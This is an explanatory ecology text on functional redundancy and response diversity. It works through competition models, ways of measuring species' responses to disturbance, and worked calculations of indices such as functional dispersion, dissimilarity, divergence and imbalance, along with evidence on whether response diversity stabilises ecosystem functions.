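Eisenhauer and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds, because if two species live in exactly the same way, one should eventually displace the other. Loreau (2004), in *Does functional redundancy exist?*, used the Lotka-Volterra model, a standard model of competition, to show that strictly redundant species cannot coexist stably.

In this model, a species grows more slowly as its own numbers and its competitor's numbers rise. Let a be the effect of a competitor relative to that of the species' own members. If a is less than 1, two grasses that would each reach 100 units of biomass alone settle at 100/(1 + a) units each when they grow together.

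If a is 0.8, each grass settles at about 56 units, and the total is 111. When one dies out, the other expands to 100, so the pasture loses 10% of its biomass rather than half. If a is 0.5, the total is 133 and the loss is 25%. If a is 1, the grasses are interchangeable and losing one doesn't reduce the total, but nothing keeps both in the pasture, and chance births and deaths will eventually eliminate one. In this model, then, the two grasses can persist together if they are largely redundant, but not if they are perfectly redundant.

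The argument also deals with biomass, but many functions do not depend closely on it, which Loreau lists as one possible basis for redundancy in nature. Two clovers could coexist because their roots draw water from different depths, and still fix nitrogen at the same rate. The argument therefore counts against redundancy among species that are identical in every respect, but much less against redundancy among species that are alike only in their effect traits. It is strongest when the function is plant growth, because the traits plants use to take up water and nutrients affect both how they compete and how much they grow.

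The theory gives some reason to expect response diversity. Eisenhauer and colleagues note that species can coexist for long only if they respond differently to changes over time or to differences between places. But those differences may not be the ones that matter in a particular disaster.

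## Measuring how each species responds

Once an assessor has listed the species that share a job, she needs to specify a disturbance and find out how each species responds to it. *Functional Ecology of Two Contrasting Freshwater Ciliated Protists in Relation to Temperature* reports growth rates for two single-celled organisms, *H. bodamicum* and *V. natans*. At 10–15 °C with plenty of food, they grow at about 0.37 and 0.45 per day. Cooling to 5 °C slows both by a similar amount, to 0.23 and 0.33. At 20 °C, *V. natans* grows at 0.83 per day, while *H. bodamicum* quickly dies off. The pair therefore has almost no response diversity to cooling but high response diversity to warming to 20 °C.

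Even "warming" would be too vague, because *H. bodamicum* grew fastest at 18 °C, only two degrees below the temperature that killed it. A usable description gives the variable that changes, the direction and size of the change, and how long it lasts. For example, *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* (Kunze, Petchey and colleagues, 2025) simulates a drop from 22 °C to 15 °C that lasts 50 time steps, followed by a return to 22 °C. The duration matters relative to the organisms' lifespans. A two-week cold spell covers several generations of *V. natans* but only a tiny part of a tree's life.

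### Traits, growth curves and field counts

The easiest way to estimate a species' response is to infer it from a trait. Bees that nest below ground suffer more from ploughing than bees that nest above it, according to *Exposure to low concentrations of pesticide stimulates ecological functioning*, so an assessor could predict much about their response from where each species nests, before anyone ploughs the field. She can also use traits to cover many species and places at once. Gladstone-Gallagher, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological network analysis of traits reveals variable response capacity to stress*, added nutrients to the sediment at 24 sites in 15 estuaries and used the traits of the animals living there to look for losses of response diversity.

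Researchers using this method often assume that the trait is linked to tolerance, and the assumption can be wrong. Nesting depth, for example, may have no bearing on how bees react to an insecticide sprayed on flowers, and varied nesting habits would then suggest protection that doesn't exist. *Expert-led priorities for a response diversity research agenda in ecology* (Ross, Barros and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends traits that directly reflect tolerance. The highest temperature an animal can endure is one such trait.

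A trait value from a table can also be wrong for the population being studied. Other species may suppress or strengthen the expression of a trait, as *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* points out. Populations of one species may also differ from each other, which a single value per species hides. Such differences can buffer a species against environmental change, but only if its populations respond differently, as de Bruin, De Laender and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intraspecific demographic and trait responses to environmental change drivers are linked*.

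A more direct method is to measure a species' performance, such as its growth or survival, at several points along an environmental gradient like temperature. The slope of the resulting response curve at a given temperature shows how the species would react to a small change from there. Ross, Petchey and colleagues (2023), in *How to measure response diversity*, built a general framework on these curves.

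Growth curves take a lot of work. The two freshwater organisms grew faster with more food, so the researchers had to vary food as well as temperature. Testing ten species at six temperatures and five food levels, with three replicates of each combination, would take 900 cultures. That may be possible for microbes, but hardly for trees or parrotfish. A curve can also mislead if it covers too narrow a range. Measuring *H. bodamicum* only up to 18 °C would show a species that benefits from warmth and miss the collapse just above that temperature.

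Field counts avoid the artificial conditions of the laboratory. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* describes each species by how its abundance changes along a gradient, such as elevation or the intensity of land use. Some species increase along the gradient, some decrease, and some do neither consistently. A grass that is most common under moderate grazing, for instance, would become more common with heavier grazing in a lightly grazed meadow but less common in a heavily grazed one.

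Field counts may cost little if a monitoring programme already exists, but starting one can mean years of waiting. Field counts also make it hard to isolate a cause. High meadows are colder than low ones, but they may also have thinner soil and fewer cattle. Differences between places can also be a poor guide to changes over time. Suding, Lavorel and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling environmental change through the community-level*, note that plant production increases much more steeply with rainfall across regions than it does within a single community from year to year, because different species grow in the wetter regions. A rancher who used the regional pattern to predict the effect of next year's rain would overestimate it.

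An experiment can separate the disturbance from other causes by comparing disturbed plots with undisturbed controls. Kunze and colleagues score each species at each time point as:

(amount in disturbed plots − amount in control plots) / (amount in disturbed plots + amount in control plots)

A species with 20 units in the disturbed plots and 60 in the controls scores (20 − 60)/(20 + 60), or −0.5. The score is −1 if the species has vanished from the disturbed plots and 0 if the disturbance made no difference. The area under a plot of the scores over time measures the species' overall response, so a species that recovers slowly has a larger negative response than one that falls just as far but recovers quickly.

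### Species alone and among competitors

A growth curve measured in the laboratory shows a species' fundamental response, which is how it reacts in isolation from other species. Counts in a meadow or an experimental community show its realised response, which includes the effects of its competitors. The two can have opposite signs. Kunze and colleagues describe a species that increases after a shock that harms it slightly, because the shock harms its competitors much more. Ecologists call this competitive release.

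The competition model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose two grasses would each reach 100 units of biomass alone, and each unit of a competitor's biomass limits a grass half as much as a unit of its own biomass does. A long drought then lowers the biomass each could reach alone to 90 units for grass A and 60 for grass B. The table shows the biomass at which each grass settles when they grow together.

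| | Before the drought | During the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Grass A alone | 100 | 90 |
| Grass B alone | 100 | 60 |
| Grass A growing with B | 67 | 80 |
| Grass B growing with A | 67 | 20 |

Drought harms both grasses, but grass A gains 13 units in the mixed pasture because its competitor loses 47. Someone with only the field counts might conclude that drought suits grass A. If a manager then replaced grass B with more grass A, the next drought would reduce grass A from 100 units to 90.

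Realised responses are therefore most useful for the community in which researchers measured them, and they may not apply after species arrive or disappear. Fundamental responses are easier to apply to another mixture of species, but they leave out competition. In the example, they would show that grass B is more sensitive, but not that grass A would increase.

Researchers disagree about how much competition matters in practice. Kunze and colleagues cite theory and a study of reef fishes in which species' different responses to the environment influenced communities more than their interactions did. They also cite a meta-analysis suggesting that changes in species interactions may affect populations more than climate change does directly. The most informative design measures species both alone and together, as Tabi, Pennekamp and colleagues did for the effects of temperature in *Species multidimensional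 effects explain idiosyncratic responses of communities to environmental change*. Few studies have the resources to do this for a large community.

### When one trait governs both the job and the tolerance

Predicting what will happen to a function requires knowing both how each species responds and what it contributes. Suding and colleagues set out a framework for combining the two. They sort plants into response groups, whose members react alike to a particular change, and separately into effect groups, whose members have similar effects on the ecosystem. They then look at how the two sets of groups overlap.

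In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three numbers for each species and adds up the results:

function after the change = sum of (n × R × E)

Here n is the species' abundance before the change. R is its response, the factor by which its abundance changes, and E is its effect, the amount of the function that each unit of abundance supplies. Abundance matters because, if two species have the same effect, one that doubles from 30 units to 60 adds ten times as much to the function as one that doubles from 3 to 6.

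Suppose a pasture has four grasses with 25 units of biomass each. Two are rich fodder and supply 3 units of forage per unit of biomass. The other two are poor fodder and supply 1, so the pasture yields 200 units of forage in total. A drought then cuts two of the four grasses to a fifth of their biomass and leaves the rest unharmed.

| Grasses that the drought cuts back | Forage after the drought | Loss |
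|---|---|---|
| Both rich grasses | 80 | 60% |
| One rich grass and one poor grass | 120 | 40% |
| Both poor grasses | 160 | 20% |

Total biomass falls from 100 units to 60 in every row, and the pasture always has two sensitive grasses and two tolerant ones. The loss of forage depends on which two are sensitive. In the first row, the two rich grasses could have replaced each other in ordinary years, but they decline together in the drought. In the last row, they also respond alike, but this does no harm because both tolerate the drought.

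The worst case is likely if one trait determines both how much of the job a species does and how easily a disturbance kills it. Suding and colleagues expect the two to depend on different traits in many plants. For example, seed production and dispersal often determine how a plant community responds to a disturbance but have little direct effect on ecosystem processes, while the chemistry of dead leaves affects how nutrients are recycled. But they also describe a trade-off between acquiring resources quickly and conserving them, which might affect both response and function. Body size may also affect both.

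Larsen, Williams and Kremen (2005), in *Extinction order and altered community structure rapidly disrupt ecosystem functioning*, studied bees pollinating crops in a mixture of farmland and natural habitat in California, and dung beetles burying dung on recently created islands in Venezuela. In both groups, large-bodied species tended to be the most prone to extinction and the most efficient at these tasks. Habitat loss therefore tended to remove the most useful species first, so calculations that assume species disappear in random order would understate the damage.

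Later work on dung beetles supports part of this account. *The Effects of Body Mass on Dung Removal Efficiency in Dung Beetles* (Nervo, Tocco and colleagues, 2014) tested eight species in the laboratory and found that the large ones removed dung more efficiently. However, *The Role of Species Traits in Mediating Functional Recovery during Matrix Restoration*, a study of regenerating forest edges, found that, for a given total biomass, beetle communities with a larger average body width removed less dung. Both findings could hold if a large beetle removes more dung than a small one but less per gram of body weight. According to the forest study, explaining responses by a single trait can also mislead, because traits such as body size tend to vary together with others.

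An assessor can check for this problem by comparing responses within each functional group, starting with the species that contribute most. A bee's tongue length and its nesting place are different traits, so a crop with open flowers might have some short-tongued pollinators that nest above ground and others that nest below it. Ploughing would then be less likely to remove them all.

### Several changes at once

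A drought may bring heat and salty soil as well as a lack of rain. *Measuring the Response Diversity of Ecological Communities Experiencing Multifarious Environmental Change* (Polazzo, Limberger and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing measures of response diversity considered only one environmental variable at a time, and extends the measurement to several.

Their method replaces the response curve with a response surface. Imagine a map with temperature along one edge and salinity along the other, where the height of the ground at each point is the species' growth rate. Current conditions are a point on the map, and an environmental change is a step from there in some direction. The species' response is the slope of the ground in that direction, which mathematicians call a directional derivative. For two variables it is:

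slope in the direction of change = u₁ × s₁ + u₂ × s₂

The numbers s₁ and s₂ are the slopes for temperature alone and salinity alone. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the direction, and their squares add up to 1. If the two variables rise equally, each u is about 0.71.

Suppose each degree of warming raises species A's growth rate by 0.02 per day and lowers species B's by 0.04. Each extra gram of salt per litre lowers A's growth rate by 0.06 and B's by 0.01.

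| Direction of change | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer | +0.020 | −0.040 |
| Saltier | −0.060 | −0.010 |
| Warmer and saltier | −0.028 | −0.035 |
| Warmer and less salty | +0.057 | −0.021 |

Whether A can make up for B as the water warms depends on how salinity changes. If the water becomes saltier, both decline at nearly the same rate, although a study of temperature alone would suggest that A can make up for B. If it becomes less salty, A's advantage is larger than such a study would suggest.

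Real surfaces are usually curved, so the slopes also depend on the starting point. Polazzo and colleagues find that response diversity depends on the average values of the environmental variables, how strongly each variable affects the species, and how much the species differ in their responses to it. They use generalised additive models, which fit smooth curves without fixing their shape in advance. The measurements require many treatments, because six temperatures and six salinities make 36 combinations for each species, compared with 12 treatments if researchers vary one factor at a time. The result also depends on how researchers scale the axes, since one degree and one gram per litre are not naturally equal steps.

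If nobody knows which way conditions will change, researchers can't choose a single direction in which to measure the slope. Polazzo and colleagues instead propose measuring a community's response capacity, which covers any possible set of future changes. Species A and B, for instance, have slopes of opposite sign in 52% of all directions on the map. That figure treats every direction as equally likely, so it overstates the pair's protection if warming usually comes with rising salinity.

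### What researchers mean by response diversity

In August and September 2023, Ross, Barros and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published on response diversity or joined the Response Diversity Network, a recently formed research group. They received 69 replies, a response rate of 18.3%. The concept was clear to 41% of respondents and unclear to 45%, a difference well within the margin of error for so small a sample. Most respondents (55%) said that response diversity had no widely accepted definition, and another 30% were unsure. The ten who said it had one did not agree on the definition.

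These figures come from a small group of specialists, most of them community ecologists. More than four fifths worked in Europe or North America, and none worked in Africa. People who find a concept unclear may also be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Still, if published experts on the subject disagree this much, readers should check what each study measured before comparing its results with another's.

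Some of the disagreement is about what the species are responding to. Several respondents asked "response to what?" in their written comments, and some worried about managers rearranging a community to increase response diversity without knowing which disturbance is coming. Ross, Barros and colleagues suggest using "response diversity" for a defined change and "response capacity" for any possible change, which would settle much of this disagreement.

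Definitions of response diversity differ on whether the species must do the same job. The 2003 definition by Elmqvist and colleagues requires it, but several later papers define response diversity without stating this condition. The 69 survey respondents could choose more than one definition from a list. Fifty chose variation in how species respond, without any mention of function, while 31 chose variation in how functionally redundant species respond, and 27 chose the diversity of response traits within a functional effect group. Many people chose several definitions, so some evidently consider them compatible.

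The broader definition is easier to apply, because researchers can measure every species' response without first deciding which species do the same job. It also suits functions to which every species contributes, such as total plant growth in a meadow. But in the example of the four grasses, it would give the same response diversity whether the drought reduced the pasture's forage by 20% or 60%, because the same set of four responses occurs in both cases. The narrower definition would at least distinguish the pasture where one of the two rich grasses survives from the pasture where both fail.

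## Calculating response diversity: a worked example

Imagine three tanks of pond water at 20 °C. Each contains four species of single-celled animals that eat bacteria, so the four form a functional group. Every species grows fastest, at 1.5 per day, at its own optimum temperature, and more slowly in warmer or cooler water:

growth rate = 1.5 − 0.05 × (temperature − optimum)²

The slope of this curve at 20 °C is the species' response to slight warming. A negative slope means that warming slows its growth.

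| | Optimum temperatures (°C) | Slopes at 20 °C (per day, per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Tank A | 16.8, 17, 17, 17.2 | −0.32, −0.30, −0.30, −0.28 |
| Tank B | 17, 19, 21, 23 | −0.30, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30 |
| Tank C | 16, 19, 20, 22 | −0.40, −0.10, 0, 0.20 |

The crudest index, which Ross and Petchey list as "binary response diversity" in *Exploring the biotic drivers of ecological stability through a global collaborative network*, records only whether the species' responses differ. With precise enough measurements, tank A would get the same result as tank B, although warming harms all four of tank A's species almost equally. Most other indices measure how much the responses differ, in which direction, or both.

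### Dispersion in trait space

An assessor who has no growth curves can use traits. In their 2010 meta-analysis of land use, Laliberté and co-workers sorted plants into groups by their effect traits, then measured how widely the members of each group were scattered in their response traits. The index they used, functional dispersion (FDis), is the average distance of the species from their group's centre:

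centre = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

FDis = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₙzₙ

Here x is a species' trait value, p is its share of the group's individuals or biomass, and z is its distance from the group's centre. If the response trait is optimum temperature and the species are equally common, the centre of tank B is 20 °C. Its species are 3, 1, 1 and 3 degrees from that centre, so its FDis is 2.0 °C. FDis is 0.1 °C for tank A and 1.75 °C for tank C.

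Abundance both moves the centre and weights the distances. If the species with an optimum of 17 °C makes up 70% of tank B and the others 10% each, the centre moves to 18.2 °C and FDis falls to 1.68 °C. The weighting stops a few stray individuals from counting as much as a common species. But it also means that a rare species adds little to FDis, even if it could become common later.

With several traits, z becomes the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per trait. An irrelevant trait can inflate the score. Suppose the four species in tank A also have salinity optima of 7, 9, 11 and 13 grams per litre. Adding this trait raises the tank's FDis from 0.1 to 2.0, although the species still respond to warming almost identically.

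Researchers often standardise traits, dividing each by its spread, so that a degree and a gram per litre carry comparable weight. This can hide the difference an assessor is looking for. Standardising the temperature optima separately in each tank changes tank A's score from 0.1 to 0.61 and tank B's from 2.0 to 0.77. Standardising once across all the tanks is safer. The documentation of fundiversity, a software package that calculates FDis, warns that another package standardises traits without notifying the user.

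A more basic limitation is that FDis does not depend on the tank's current temperature. Tank B would still score 2.0 at 24 °C, even though every species in it has a lower optimum and further warming would slow them all.

### From growth curves to slopes

The method Ross and colleagues published in 2023 takes current conditions into account. A researcher finds the slope of every species' response curve at one temperature, calculates an index from those slopes, and repeats this at other temperatures along the gradient. The resulting curve shows where response diversity is high and where it is low, and she can summarise it by its median. If several variables change at once, she can use slopes in the direction of the change.

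Ross and Petchey apply the method to four real species of single-celled animals, including *Paramecium caudatum*, at temperatures from 18 to 26 °C. The median dissimilarity (an index explained below) was 1.18 when performance was measured as growth rate and 1.07 when it was measured as carrying capacity, the population size that the environment can support. Because the score depends on the measure of performance, a published score needs to come with the measure used.

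### Dissimilarity

Response dissimilarity measures how much species' responses differ in size. It adapts a formula that Leinster and Cobbold published in *Measuring diversity* (2012) for counting species while allowing for their similarity:

D = [Σ pᵢ × (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1)]^(1/(1 − q))

(Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ × pⱼ

The shares, pᵢ, add up to 1. Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of species i and j, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. (Zp)ᵢ is therefore the average similarity between species i and an individual picked at random from the community, including members of species i itself. Leinster and Cobbold call this a species' ordinariness. The number q sets how strongly the index discounts rare species. Kunze and colleagues, following the 2023 method, set it to zero, and the formula becomes:

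D = Σ pᵢ/(Zp)ᵢ

The result is an effective number of distinct species. Four equally common species score 1 if they are identical and 4 if they have nothing in common.

To apply the formula to responses, a researcher has to turn the distance between two slopes into a similarity. A common conversion is e^(−distance), which gives 1 for identical slopes and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first species in tank B has distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the four species, counting itself. The similarities are 1, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.55, which average 0.76. The fourth species has the same average by symmetry, and the two in the middle average 0.83. With equal shares:

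D = 0.25/0.76 + 0.25/0.83 + 0.25/0.83 + 0.25/0.76 = 1.26

Tank A scores 1.02 and tank C scores 1.25. The index separates tank A, where the responses are nearly identical, from the other two tanks, but it barely distinguishes tank B from tank C.

Anyone who copies the formula from a later paper should check how that paper defines the inputs. Kunze and colleagues describe pᵢ as "species responses" and Z as a dissimilarity matrix, and neither description works if taken literally. The pᵢ have to be shares, which add up to 1, but the responses in tank B add up to zero. If Z contained distances, identical species would have an ordinariness of zero and the formula would divide by zero. Kunze and colleagues say that identical responses score 1, which is correct for shares and similarities, so the problem is probably in their description rather than their calculations.

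They also give 2 as the maximum, whereas the original formula allows a score as high as the number of species. The lower maximum makes sense if similarity is e^(−distance) and all responses lie between −1 and 1, because the score then cannot exceed 2 however many species there are.

Dissimilarity has two weaknesses as a measure of protection. First, with this conversion, it depends on the units. Expressing growth per week instead of per day multiplies every slope by seven and raises tank B's score from 1.26 to 2.80, although the species haven't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same units and the same conversion. The difference between 1.18 and 1.07 in the real example is also hard to interpret, because growth rate and carrying capacity have different units.

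The second is that dissimilarity ignores direction. At 24 °C the slopes in tank B are −0.70, −0.50, −0.30 and −0.10. The differences between them are the same as at 20 °C, so dissimilarity is still 1.26, but now no species benefits from warming.

### Divergence

Response divergence measures how far the largest gain and the largest decline balance. Its formula uses the highest response (max), the lowest response (min) and the range, which is max minus min:

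divergence = (range − | |max| − |min| |)/range

The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. In tank C, the highest response is 0.20 and the lowest is −0.40, so the range is 0.60. Without their signs, the two extremes differ by 0.20, so divergence is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.60, or 0.67.

In tank B, the extreme responses are 0.30 and −0.30. Their absolute values are equal, so divergence is 1. In tank A, the extremes are −0.28 and −0.32. Their absolute values differ by 0.04, which equals the range, so divergence is 0. Divergence is always 0 when all the responses have the same sign.

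If the extremes have opposite signs, the formula simplifies to twice the smaller absolute value divided by the range. For tank C, that is 2 × 0.20/0.60.

The next table compares the scores at 20 °C, with all species equally common. The mean response is the sum of the responses divided by the number of species.

| | Functional dispersion (°C) | Dissimilarity | Divergence | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
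| Tank A | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Tank B | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1 | 0 |
| Tank C | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.67 | −0.075 |

The indices rank the tanks in the same order in this example, but they don't always do so. Kunze and colleagues compared dissimilarity with divergence in simulated communities, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put communities in exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.88 for species' fundamental responses, measured in isolation, but only 0.2 for their realised responses, measured among competitors.

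Divergence also depends heavily on the starting temperature.

| Divergence at | 17 °C | 19 °C | 20 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tank B | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tank C | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Tank B has the highest score at 20 °C but scores zero at 17 °C, where warming harms none of its species. A low score can therefore mean that every species benefits from warming.

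### What divergence leaves out

Tank A's score of 1 at 17 °C comes from slopes of −0.02, 0, 0 and 0.02. Its species are so close to their optima that they hardly respond, yet the tank scores the same as tank B at 20 °C, where the slopes are fifteen times as steep. Divergence depends only on the ratio of the highest slope to the lowest, so their absolute size doesn't affect it.

It also ignores every species between the extremes. Responses of −0.30, −0.30, −0.30 and 0.30 give the maximum divergence of 1, although three of the four species decline and the mean response is −0.15. In a group of twenty, the divergence would still be 1 if nineteen species declined by 0.30 and one gained 0.30.

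The formula also leaves out abundance, so the one species that gains counts the same whether it makes up half the community or a thousandth of it. Kunze and colleagues removed very rare species from their simulated communities before the analysis to keep them from having too much influence on the realised responses. Such a cut-off can change the score, especially if it removes a species with one of the extreme responses.

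If all the responses are equal, the range is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The score is therefore undefined both for four species that all decline by 0.30 and for four that are all unaffected, although the first group would leave a function vulnerable and the second would protect it well. The two groups can be distinguished by their mean response.

Because the index relies on two extremes, it is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose warming has no effect on any of four species, but each measured slope includes a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The errors will have mixed signs seven times out of eight, so the group will usually appear to have some divergence when it has none. An assessor can guard against this by checking whether each slope is clearly different from zero before interpreting the score.

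Another way to limit the influence of extreme estimates is to measure response diversity by the interquartile range, which is the range spanned by the middle half of the responses. *Large-scale environmental DNA survey reveals niche axes of a regional coastal fish community* uses this measure. The study had estimated the probability that each species was present, so it generated 100 possible communities for each place and averaged their interquartile ranges.

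The interquartile range for the group of twenty species would be zero, because nineteen of them respond identically. Zero is more reasonable than a perfect score if the twentieth response is an error, but if it is real, the index leaves out the only species that might keep the function going. The interquartile range can also be wide when every species declines, so it needs to be paired with a measure of the direction of the responses.

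### A large change instead of a small one

A slope describes the response to a small change from current conditions. If tank B warms from 20 °C to 24 °C, the growth rates of its four species change by −2.0, −1.2, −0.4 and +0.4 per day. The third species had a positive slope at 20 °C, but its growth rate falls because 24 °C is well above its optimum of 21 °C. Divergence calculated from these changes is 0.33 and the mean response is −0.8, compared with 1 and 0 when calculated from the slopes.

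Kunze and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating each fundamental response as the growth rate during a pulse disturbance minus the growth rate in undisturbed conditions, instead of as a slope. They put these differences into the same formulas, and did the same with the areas under the curve that they used for realised responses. Slopes suit conditions that drift or fluctuate a little around a starting point, while differences are better for a heatwave of known size.

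### Balancing gains and losses

The mean response includes every species' response with its sign, which makes it a useful check on the other indices. Kunze and colleagues point out that it can be zero either because gains and losses cancel, as in tank B, or because no species responds. Dissimilarity can distinguish these cases, since it is exactly 1 if no species responds.

The mean they calculate gives every species equal weight. In 2025 Polazzo and three co-workers proposed a measure called imbalance, in *The imbalance of nature*. They based it on fundamental responses and, as Kunze and colleagues describe the method, weighted each response by the species' proportion in the community. A simple calculation on that principle multiplies each response, r, by the species' share, p, adds up the results and drops any minus sign:

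imbalance = | p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ |

If the species in tank B are equally common, the gains and losses cancel and imbalance is 0. If the species with the slope of −0.30 makes up 70% of the tank and the others 10% each, the weighted slopes add up to −0.18 (−0.21 − 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03), and imbalance is 0.18. Divergence is 1 in both cases.

If the species do not affect one another, the weighted sum, before its sign is dropped, shows how quickly the growth rate of the whole community starts to change as the water warms. A sum of −0.18 means that the community's growth rate initially falls by 0.18 per day for each degree of warming. Common species get more weight because there are more of them, so they contribute more to that change.

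According to *Response balance* (Petchey, Polazzo and colleagues, 2026), measures of response diversity and balance look promising partly because they combine the stability of each population with the asynchrony between populations. Either can make imbalance low. Experiments need to test whether combining the two makes imbalance a better predictor of a community's stability than the other indices.

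Imbalance is also limited because it drops the minus sign. This suits someone studying how far a community departs from its usual state, but not someone who relies on the community's output. A tank whose species all gain by 0.30 has the same imbalance as one whose species all decline by 0.30, but only the second is likely to leave too many bacteria uneaten.

Like functional dispersion, imbalance gives little weight to a rare species that could become common later, because it uses the species' shares before the disturbance. Those shares also don't measure how much of the job each species does. Suppose the four species in tank B are equally common, but the one with the slope of −0.30 eats three times as many bacteria as each of the others. Weighting the responses by bacteria eaten instead of by abundance gives (3 × −0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30)/6, or −0.10, so the responses no longer balance.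 An assessor who knows how much each species contributes should weight the responses by contribution.

### Indices from field data

All the tank calculations assumed a measured growth curve for every species. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* instead uses field counts from 150 plots that differed in how intensively people used the land. The researchers averaged each species' abundance in each plot from 2008 to 2022, sorted the plots by land-use intensity, and then smoothed the abundances by averaging over ten neighbouring plots at a time.

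This gave each species a curve of abundance against land-use intensity, and the researchers scored the dissimilarity of every pair of curves from 0 to 1. The score compares whole curves, so it doesn't depend on choosing one point on the gradient. But you can't tell from it which species would gain from a particular change, because two very different curves may both slope downwards at the intensity where the change happens. The researchers included only species found on at least 25 plots, which left 96 of 149. The 53 they excluded probably included some rare species that might have served as insurance.

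A species' response to a given change may also depend on the season, its food supply or the other species present, and a single curve doesn't capture this variation. A team led by National Taiwan University has developed a method that estimates how each species' responses to its surroundings and to other organisms vary over time. The method may suit long monitoring records better than short surveys, which would contain too few observations to follow the changes.

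### Choosing an index

Each index leaves something out, so an assessor will usually need at least two, one for how much the responses differ and one for whether the community gains or loses overall. The individual responses are also worth publishing so that others can apply different weights.

| Question | Index | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do the species' tolerances vary? | Functional dispersion | Current conditions, and which species would gain or lose |
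| How different are the sizes of the responses? | Dissimilarity | Whether the species gain or decline |
| Does the largest gain match the largest decline? | Divergence | Abundance, the absolute size of the responses, and every species between the extremes |
| How varied are the responses in the middle of the group? | Interquartile range | Unusual species, and the direction of the responses |
| Does the average species gain or lose? | Mean response | Abundance, and differences between species |
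| Do gains and losses cancel once common species count for more? | Imbalance | Whether the overall change is a gain or a loss, and how abundances will shift |

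## Testing whether response diversity keeps a function stable

An index of response diversity is useful only if communities that score high on it maintain their functions better than communities that score low. Few researchers have tested this. Kunze and colleagues note that most work on response diversity has been conceptual, and that most studies with data treat it as an outcome rather than a predictor of stability.

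### What a fair test needs

A test of whether response diversity keeps a function stable is fairer when it measures responses and stability separately. Researchers can measure species' responses in single-species cultures or other plots, then use them to predict the stability of communities that played no part in the measurement. Suppose instead that a researcher counts two grasses for ten years and uses the same counts to calculate both how differently they responded to the weather and how steady their total was. If one grass did well whenever the other did badly, even by chance, the response score will be high and the total will be steady. These two results are almost the same fact, so they give little reason to expect a steady total in year eleven.

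The test also needs to measure responses to the change that the community then undergoes. Grasses that differ in how they cope with drought may all die in the same flood.

Differences in the number of species can also make a test misleading. Ten species usually span a wider range of responses than two, but their total is usually steadier anyway because unrelated ups and downs partly cancel. Researchers can deal with this by comparing communities with equal numbers of species. They also can't use the number of species as a substitute for response diversity. In *Biodiversity a double edged sword for ecological stability*, Pennekamp reports that many species in his team's experiment reacted similarly to warming, which limited how much they could buffer the ecosystem.

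The test also needs to account for dominance. If four equally common species fluctuate independently, and each typically varies by 50% around its average, their total varies by 25%. If one of them makes up 85% of the community and the others 5% each, the total varies by 43%. Functional dispersion, which weights species by abundance, also tends to be low when one species dominates, so it could appear to predict stability even if the species' responses did not affect it.

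*Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities* separated these influences in 40 communities of winter annuals followed for 13 years across four climates. Asynchrony between species and the averaging effect of having more species stabilised the communities most, and asynchrony did so regardless of the number of species. Asynchrony describes what the species did during those 13 years, so it helps to explain why a total stayed steady, but it doesn't show that the steadiness could have been predicted from the species' tolerances.

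### Microbes in fluctuating temperatures

Experiments with laboratory microbes come closest to a fair test, because researchers can grow each species alone before mixing them. In *Testing a Biological Mechanism of the Insurance Hypothesis in Experimental Aquatic Communities* (2009), Leary and Petchey measured each species' responses in isolation. Kunze and colleagues list the study among those in which greater response diversity went with steadier community biomass in a fluctuating environment.

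*The imbalance of nature* reports a later experiment with single-celled organisms, in which Polazzo and his co-workers varied the number of species and the mixture of responses. They exposed the communities to fluctuating temperatures at several nutrient concentrations. Communities with lower imbalance, in which gains and losses came closer to cancelling, had steadier biomass. The number of species had no effect on stability. Because the researchers chose the mixtures, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation in the field.

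Low imbalance made the total steadier through both asynchrony and the stability of each population. Measuring only how much the species differed would have missed the second effect.

The researchers' statistical model, in which imbalance acts through synchrony and population stability, explained 90% of the observed variation in stability. Any model that includes these two quantities should explain most of that variation, whatever determines them, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Thibaut and colleagues showed that the relative variability of a total depends only on synchrony and the average variability of the species. If the species vary by 40% on average and the synchrony index is 0.25, for example, the total must vary by 20%.

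The researchers calculated imbalance twice, once from species grown alone and once from species in mixtures. They concluded that fundamental responses, which are measured in isolation, were the main drivers of stability. If this holds outside the laboratory, an assessor could learn a good deal about a community without measuring how every species affects every other.

### Bees and birds

Field evidence is weaker and less consistent. Winfree and Kremen (2009) measured response diversity in wild bees by how species' abundances changed after disturbances. *Diversity of response and effect traits provides complementary information* (Hordley, Gillings and colleagues, 2021) reports that greater response diversity in that study contributed to a more stable abundance of pollinators. Response diversity and stability were both calculated from numbers of bees, so this test is less independent than one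 that starts with single-species cultures.

Cariveau and co-workers (2013) also studied native pollinators, and compared how each species' abundance, or the pollination it provided, varied with land cover. They stated the result in their title, *Response Diversity to Land Use Occurs but Does Not Consistently Stabilise Ecosystem Services*.

A made-up example shows how both parts of that title can be true. Suppose one bee species makes 80 of every 100 visits to a crop and two others make 10 each. Farmers then plough more land. The common bee declines by half, one of the scarce bees doubles, and the other doesn't change. The three species respond differently, but the crop now gets 70 visits instead of 100. Pollination holds steady only if the bees that gain make enough extra visits to replace those that are lost.

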